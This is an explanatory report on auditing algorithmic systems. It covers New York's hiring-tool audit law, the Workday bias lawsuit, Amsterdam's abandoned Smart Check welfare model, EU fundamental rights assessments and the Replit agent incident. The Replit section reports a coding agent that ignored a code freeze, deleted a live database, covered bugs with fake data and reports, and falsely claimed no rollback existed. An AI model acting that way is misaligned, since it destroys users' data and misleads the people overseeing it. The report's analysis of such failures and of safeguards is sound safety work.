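In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective" and faulted both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one. Employsome reports that 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline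 about hiring tools were misrouted.

DCWP struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. These are the employers the law most needs to reach. Applicants can't help find them, because people who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call a hotline.

The city has since increased its enforcement effort but kept the same formula. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Sam Levine, who previously worked in enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026, and the department has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive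 enforcement across the department's work. In October 2026 the city was developing a wider strategy on how AI affects workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

Extra inspectors will help most if they ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the output. If inspectors only search company websites for missing audits, they will have the same problem as the students.

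### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio uses no information about job performance, so it can't show whether a fair tool is also useful. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group, even though it ignored who could do the job. The ratio also doesn't show whether a tool wrongly rejects good candidates more often in one group than in another. That is a different measure of fairness, and it requires knowing who would have done well.

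The audit's required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. They do not include age or disability, although federal law prohibits discrimination on both grounds. A tool that favours recent graduates could therefore have perfect ratios in every required category while rejecting almost everyone over 50. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the choice of groups and the reliability of the data among the problems they met at Eticas, an audit firm.

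Recruiters can also make a tool look better or worse than it is. Suppose the software recommends 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. Recruiters notice and invite another 20 women. If the auditor counts the people who advanced, the ratio is 1.00, and the employer learns of the problem only when those recruiters leave or get too busy to correct the software. For a tool that only scores people, the calculation is based on the scores and excludes recruiters' later decisions.

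### The case for a single number

Outsiders can still check this audit, unlike the unpublished results from Singapore, because the rule makes employers publish each group's number of applicants and selection rate along with the ratio. An outsider can use the same kind of figures to find a mistake in DCWP's first example. In the table by race, 204 of 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants advance, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table that also divides applicants by sex, the Hispanic or Latino men and women add up to only 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the table by race has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections.

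A standard formula has other advantages. Eticas wrote software to run the required tests, which should make audits cheaper, and an employer can compare this year's ratio with last year's if the data come from the same jobs. Gerchick and colleagues could study 116 audits only because the law required employers to publish them. The law may also have changed employers' behaviour without any fines. In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, though they may have dropped fair tools along with biased ones.

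The ratio therefore seems worth having as a minimum. The law's larger weaknesses are that it lets employers exempt themselves and doesn't require them to act on a bad result. Illinois addresses the second weakness more directly. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

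### What a lawsuit can reach

A court can demand evidence that no published summary contains. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

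Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) describes Lin's answer as depending on whose criteria were used to screen applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible. Workday could be responsible, because the applicants allege that its own AI rejects some people and recommends others.

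In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, including for people outside the state (Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

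The lawsuit has produced some facts that a Local Law 144 audit would not. HR Dive reports that Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. A Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers.

But the applicants have not obtained the data they need to calculate selection rates across Workday's customers. According to Strydom, the court refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, and found in July that Workday did not possess them because they are in password-protected accounts that it may not freely enter. The court also let Workday keep confidential its bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

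On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and refuse the wider class action the applicants had requested in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says applicants described the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

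That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because, with about 13 applications for every offer, most people get rejected whether or not the software is biased. Testing for bias requires comparing rejection rates between groups, which accounts from rejected applicants can't provide. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

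An employer that complies with Local Law 144 must obtain selection rates by race and sex every year, before anyone sues, and publish a summary. The required rates don't cover age, which is the basis of the one claim that thousands of people have already joined. Strydom advises employers not to rely on a supplier's tests for their own defence, and to record which AI features they switched on, what criteria they set and why.

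## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: assessing harm to the people affected

New York's audit compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups, but it doesn't cover what happens to the people the tool wrongly rejects. Amsterdam tried to assess the harm to individuals before relying on a model. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigators to examine. The city tested the model for bias, sought outside reviews and consulted welfare recipients. It abandoned the project after a live pilot in 2023.

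We know more about Smart Check than about most such systems because the city gave several versions of it to journalists. MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and a nonprofit newsroom investigated it together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their findings, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them and the journalists received only totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city. The city couldn't exactly reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the conclusions.

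Amsterdam was cautious because of a national scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles to try to detect fraud. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the entire government resigned.

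### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and this may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

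Amsterdam intended Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

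The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Staff could see how much each input, such as an applicant's assets, had raised or lowered the score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The inputs did not include gender, nationality or age. The city also tried to avoid proxies, inputs that indirectly reveal such characteristics. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school whose admissions model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. The school removes nationality from the model, but the results stay the same because postcodes are closely related to nationality.

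The training data were harder to clean up. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, it could learn to repeat them. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned of this. The city also admitted that staff had to judge for themselves which past cases had merited investigation.

Employees, not the model, decided whether a flagged applicant received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

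### Consulting the people it would score

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and a more general AI impact assessment.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve the plan. City staff first presented it in autumn 2021. After the council's feedback, they removed some of the model's inputs, including some that could introduce bias, such as age. Two more meetings failed to persuade the members. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

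The city went ahead despite the council's call to stop. *Citizen panel*, on the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design but doesn't mention that call. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, and says there was too much emotion in the group about the benefits system.

De Koning may be right that no redesign would have won them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right to appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. That is a reason to settle the objection before building the model rather than treat it as advice on the inputs. The council could influence how Smart Check worked but not whether the city used it. Amsterdam's elected city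 council had little more influence, as its members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

### Choosing what to equalise

The city wanted to share the burden of wrongful investigations evenly between groups. A flag is wrongful if the application did not merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, and which group it treated worse depends on the measure.

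| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application was in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

New York's impact ratio uses the kind of comparison in the first row. By the first three measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken. The percentages are far higher than real applicants would have faced. They imply that about half of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation, which suggests that the data came from past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

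Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of the whole group wrongly flagged. It rejected the fourth for focusing too much on the model's efficiency and too little on harm to vulnerable groups. The second measure is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to check only the flagged applications. For the third, it would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

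But equalising one measure can leave the others unequal. In this invented example, the model flags half of the applications that merit investigation in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that merit investigation | 100 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
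| Chance of a flag for someone whose application is in order | 11% (100 of 900) | 14% (100 of 700) |
| Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 67% (100 of 150) | 40% (100 of 250) |

This model fully meets Amsterdam's measure of fairness, but an honest applicant in Group B is more likely to be wrongly flagged than one in Group A, because each group receives 100 wrongful flags and Group B has fewer honest applicants. While the groups differ in their share of honest applicants, no adjustment can equalise both measures unless it eliminates all wrongful flags. The city therefore had to decide whose complaint mattered most, which a data scientist can't settle by calculation.

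### Corrected on old applications, biased on new ones

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged.

The analysts corrected this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that hadn't, they did the reverse. The model then learned from data in which non-Western applicants made fewer errors than the records showed. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

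The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which group had more wrongful flags at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
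| Parenthood | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The row on parents comes from the journalists' analysis. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children, so it missed that its correction for nationality had made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The pilot also failed on efficiency. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of correct flags barely changed. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and 40% of those flags are correct. They find 28 problem applications and wrongly flag 42 people. A model that flags 100 people with the same share of correct flags finds 40 problem applications and wrongly flags 60 people. The city might count the 12 extra finds as a gain, but 18 more people would be wrongly suspected, a harm to society that wouldn't appear in the city's accounts.

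Lighthouse Reports found the decline hard to explain fully, but part of it probably came from the threshold. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. In data split evenly between good and bad applications, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application merits investigation, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications merit it, the odds start at 7 to 93 instead of even, and multiplying them by 1.27 gives a chance of about 9%. The model would therefore flag many people who were very unlikely to have done anything wrong, which a higher threshold would have fixed.

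The change in bias is harder to explain. Reweighting equalised the share of people wrongly flagged in one set of past applicants, but the shares can differ in another set even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model flags people who have claimed benefits before and people who have moved often. Among 1,000 past Dutch applicants, 100 honest ones had claimed before, and among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 100 honest ones had moved often, so 10% of each group was wrongly flagged. If those numbers are 150 and 80 per 1,000 over the next few months, the shares become 15% and 8%, and the bias is now against Dutch applicants.

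Chance may also have contributed to the gap. In an invented example, 800 men and 800 women apply, and the model wrongly flags 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. A pilot of 1,600 people may therefore be too small to tell a biased model from a fair one, and a biased model could also have looked fair by chance.

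De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city later estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The assessment that EU law will require

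Amsterdam assessed its model's effect on people's rights before any AI law required it to. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets public benefits and many used in hiring, education and credit.

In the text the EU adopted in 2024, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt, even though the tool is high-risk. Deployers of systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are also exempt.

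The assessment has six parts. The right-hand column applies them to Smart Check.

| What the deployer must describe | For Smart Check |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | First screening of welfare applications, before three employees' checks |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every new application for the length of the pilot |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including migrants, women and parents |
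| The specific risks of harm to them | Late payments, intrusive investigations, unequal treatment |
| How people will oversee the system | Training and instructions so that staff don't trust the score too much |
| What it will do if harm occurs | Who can stop the system, and how applicants can complain |

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. It can reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, compared the two assessments and found that 22 of the Act's 25 high-risk uses also need a data protection assessment, and the other three may need one.

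The older assessment is stricter in one respect. It must cover whether processing the data is necessary and proportionate. If the risk remains high, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can order it to stop. Article 27's list contains no test of necessity and sets no level of harm at which a deployer must abandon the system. Article 27 also doesn't require the deployer to consult the people affected, though the Act's preamble encourages this, so a city could comply without meeting a group like the Participation Council.

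The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act to give deployers more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products.

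### Following information from supplier to decision

Amsterdam built its own model, so it had the code and the training data, but most deployers buy a system and have to assess its effects using what the supplier tells them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a case with three parties: the developer of a general-purpose model, a company that builds a recruitment tool on it, and the employer. The company that builds the tool is responsible for its compliance, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. If it doesn't, the employer has too little information to oversee the tool properly.

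Even full disclosure by the supplier does not show what the employer's staff do with the output. In October, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) reported in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* on a large public-sector organisation that used an AI tool to support recruitment. Working with an outside auditor, they examined both the supplier's system and the organisation's own hiring process.

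Their method maps the whole decision. Each piece of information, such as an application or a score, is a "site". Each step that turns one piece of information into another is a "channel", whether software or a person carries it out. The arrows run only forwards, from the first inputs to the final decision, so an assessor can start from an error and trace every later step it could affect. The map distinguishes bias, a systematic departure from what a step is supposed to do, from impact, the harm to people further along. If a later step catches the biased result, the path ends there and the bias does no harm.

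Over-reliance on a tool is an example of a risk that appears only on such a map. Suppose a supplier tests how well its tool ranks applicants, assuming that a recruiter will read every application, but the recruiter is busy and reads only the top 20. Officially, a person considers both the score and the application, but everyone below 20th place is judged on the score alone. The supplier's test results would be the same whether or not the recruiter read every application, so the employer would have to watch its own recruiters to discover the difference.

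Brännström and colleagues report that the map helped them find potential risks and compare the tool's intended use with its actual use. They were evaluating their own method in a single organisation, and their paper is more about how the method performed than about what they found. The study is reasonable evidence that assessors can work this way, but not that they will find more problems than they would with a checklist.

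The same approach would have made Amsterdam's analysis more precise. The published bias figures count wrongful flags, but the first employee could discard a flag before anyone asked for bank statements. A wrongful flag that this employee catches may cause the applicant a short delay, while one that gets through can lead to a home visit. To measure harm, the city needed to count wrongful flags by group both before and after that first human check. Amsterdam used the Dutch government's template for human rights assessments, which Brännström and colleagues include among the tools that treat an AI system as a single unit.

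### Did the assessment work?

Those who think the assessment worked can point to the first model. Without the bias tests, the city might have started using a system that wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western ones. The city found the problem by testing the model on old applications, so the errors harmed no one. When the corrected model failed in the pilot, the city ended the pilot after a few months. It also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which few organisations check before they automate a task.

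Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. He says Amsterdam used every tool the responsible-AI field recommends and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He considers it illegitimate to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. He also warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The pilot's 1,600 applicants were hardly enough to test for that. Dividing them by sex, nationality and parenthood gives eight groups averaging 200 people, each with perhaps 20 wrongful flags.

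Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI by public bodies for decisions like these, while the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whose diagrams appear in Amsterdam's handbook, finds the question difficult. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

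The city gave some consideration to whether Smart Check should exist. In a paragraph on proportionality in the Algorithm Register, it argued that the model selects applications for investigation better than staff do, so fewer people will be investigated needlessly. This was a forecast, and the pilot showed it was wrong. The Participation Council objected that the city would score everyone to find 3%. That objection didn't depend on the model's accuracy, and the city could have answered it in 2022 without building anything. As of its last update in September 2025, the register listed Smart Check as out of use but still included the claim that it was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

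The strongest argument against the critics is that Amsterdam dropped the model and went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

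## Replit's deleted database: analysing and insuring the failures of AI agents

In Amsterdam, an employee looked at each of the model's flags before anyone started an investigation. But an AI agent can change records or send money without waiting for a person. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing.

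The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Lemkin spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with the agent and posted about it daily. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to July 17, when Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports. The next day, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database.

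Lemkin had imposed what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to show every proposed change before making it. By SaaStr's own count, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But these instructions were all text in a conversation, and SaaStr found that nobody could enforce a true freeze on Replit's platform.

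The agent's permissions let it take actions that its instructions prohibited. It had direct access to live data because the app's development and live versions shared one database, which SaaStr's team had never imagined. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy, was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. According to the guide, this covered the development environment. The live records were in the same database as the development data, which had exposed them to the agent but probably also made them easy to restore.

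Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent later described its actions as a catastrophic error in judgment. Several news reports repeated its explanation that it had "panicked". An auditor should give this explanation little weight, and the command log is much better evidence. A language model asked why it did something will generate a plausible answer, and this one had just generated a false answer about backups.

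Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20 by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit (2025) announced on August 1 that the agent could now consult the documentation, and that a new database screen made it easier to tell development and live databases apart. The company also introduced a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

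### Tracing who controlled what

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out how a system could cause harm. The method assumes that accidents can happen even if every part works as designed. Replit's database, for example, worked correctly when it carried out a valid command to delete records.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps. Analysts first list the losses that matter to the people involved and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. For SaaStr, the losses include live records and staff time. One hazard is that a command nobody approved can change live data. Another is that the person in charge has false information about the state of the data.

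The second step is to map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. A controller can be a person, an organisation or software.

| Controller | What it could do | Where its information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Set the agent's permissions and provide backups | Customers' complaints and its own monitoring |
| Lemkin | Give instructions in the chat and start a rollback | The app, and the agent's own messages |
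| The agent | Write code and run database commands | The chat and the results of its commands |

Lemkin's main way to control the agent was to give it instructions in the form of requests, and much of the information he had for checking whether it had followed them came from the agent itself.

In the third step, the analysts consider how each action could be unsafe by checking what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. In the fourth, they look for causes and write requirements that would prevent them. Applied to Replit, these two steps might produce the following table. The failure described in the last row didn't happen in July 2025, but it becomes possible once the platform asks for approval.

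| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live records | It shares a database with the live app and misreads an empty result as a fault | The agent's login cannot change live data |
| The platform carries out a change during a freeze | The freeze exists only as text in the chat | The platform refuses all changes until a named person lifts the freeze |
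| The customer starts a rollback too late, or never | The agent reports that no backup exists | The platform lists the backups on a page that the agent cannot edit |
| The customer approves a harmful change | The request doesn't show what will be lost | The approval screen states which tables and how many records the change affects |

Replit's changes meet the first requirement for databases that it manages. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads from a copy. But if the agent deletes a table or column in the development database, it is also deleted from the live one when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test them on a copy and waits for approval. A customer who approves without reading could still lose data. For instance, a customer who renames a column must confirm that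 it is a rename, or the column's contents are lost.

An app can also use an outside database that the customer has connected. Replit's restriction on its own live databases wouldn't necessarily protect an outside one, so an auditor should check whether the app uses one. The documentation explains how to check.

Access to the documentation only partly meets the third requirement. The agent is more likely to give the right answer about backups, but the customer still hears it from the agent. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

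SaaStr could probably have found the shared database before the accident, because completing the map requires asking which database the agent's commands reach. A benchmark of coding ability would not have prompted anyone to ask this.

### What analysts have found with STPA

According to Hong and colleagues, most research on hazard analysis for AI has only discussed how people might apply such analysis, except in areas such as self-driving cars. The published cases are mostly demonstrations, which show what kinds of problem STPA can find but not whether it reduces losses.

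*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a sepsis alert for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. Some of the unsafe actions it identified were technical, such as a pump delivering too little insulin. Others came from poor design choices or from teams failing to pass on safety requirements. A common cause was missing feedback between teams, as when developers train a model on data that another group prepared long before.

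They also found that an AI system's place on the map can change. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the sepsis alert, the alert in effect controls the doctors, though it is officially only advice. And they identified a cause that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, which is that an AI system's abilities can outgrow its safeguards. A written instruction may be enough for an assistant that only suggests code. After an update lets the assistant run the code, the same instruction is the only thing protecting the database.

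Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA to write rules for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it also emails a colleague to explain why and mentions the treatment. The agent is allowed to take each of these steps, but together they cause harm.

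The analysis starts with the loss of privacy and ends with a rule that software can enforce: an email must not contain data that should be kept from its recipient. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four groups. Software outside the agent intercepts each action and either blocks it, requires another action to follow it, allows it or asks the user. For Replit, the software might block deletions in the live database, require a backup before any change to its structure, allow the agent to read the development data and ask a person before publishing. Asking about every action would provide less protection than it seems to, because people stop reading requests when they get too many.

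Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in a mathematical model of the agent. A program searched every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found private data leaking into an email, and with them it found no violation. This is stronger evidence than a test in which the agent behaved well, but the guarantee depends on correct labels. If someone marks the medical appointment as public, the rule will not block it. Doshi and colleagues also limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose agent. A coding agent that can build any kind of app is much closer to general-purpose.

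The main practical objection to STPA is the work it takes. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each of the 50, but the researchers pursued safeguards for only three. Analysing all the losses cost less than $2 in model fees, so most of the work is now deciding which results matter. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats AI tools for safety analysis as relevant to safety themselves, and applies STPA to them.

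Organisations may also struggle to find time for hazard analysis. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which draws on interviews with 30 practitioners, suggests that the method could add useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into the pace of the industry.

### Rating failures one at a time

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it is to detect. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

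Here is how a team might have rated Replit's agent before the incident. The ratings are invented.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents test results | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |
| Changes code during a freeze | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |
| Deletes live records | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Wrongly reports that no backup exists | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |

A team that followed these numbers would work on the test results first and treat the deletion of live records as no more urgent than an unwanted code change.

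The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose an occurrence rating of 3 means once in 1,000 sessions and a rating of 9 means once in three sessions. Suppose also that losing the live records costs $500,000 and an unwanted code change costs $200. The deletion then costs an average of $500 per session and the code change $67, though both have a risk priority number of 216.

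Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further problems. The products range from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, so very different failures often tie. Small changes in a rating also have uneven effects. For example, two failures with severity ratings of 3 and 8 can both score 192 (3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8). Raising each severity rating by one point takes the first score to 256 but the second only to 216, although the second failure is far more severe.

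They also compared three years of incident reports with two hospital teams' analyses of how staff gave two antibiotics. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 incidents. Neither team had listed missed doses, the most common failure in the reports, which accounted for seven of the other nine incidents. The sample is small, and staff don't report everything. Even so, a team rating an AI agent should probably read about other companies' incidents before it lists the ways the agent could fail.

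In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to sort alerts from an agent already running. They replaced the detection rating with exposure, meaning how far a failure's effects spread and how long they last. They then assigned each alert one of four severity levels and sent alerts in the top two to a person.

In a test on invented audit documents, this sorting left people with 243 alerts to investigate and sent 10,210 to automatic tracking, cutting the workload by a factor of 43. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so a reviewer who read all 243 alerts might still have missed the errors. Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, and they tested only one system, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

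FMEA and STPA tend to find overlapping but different problems. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both to how developers filter training data for an image generator. They found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe actions with STPA, many of them about filters that remove too much or too little. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its requirements too late for anyone to use them. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

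STPA seems better for finding a failure like Replit's, which combined a shared database, an unenforced freeze and a false report. But it doesn't estimate likelihood, so a deployer also needs frequencies and costs to decide what to fix first. Writing these as ranges in real units is better than multiplying ranks.

### Records an auditor needs afterwards

Most of what is publicly known about the Replit incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. These show that something went badly wrong, but an auditor would need records from the platform to establish the cause and check the repair.

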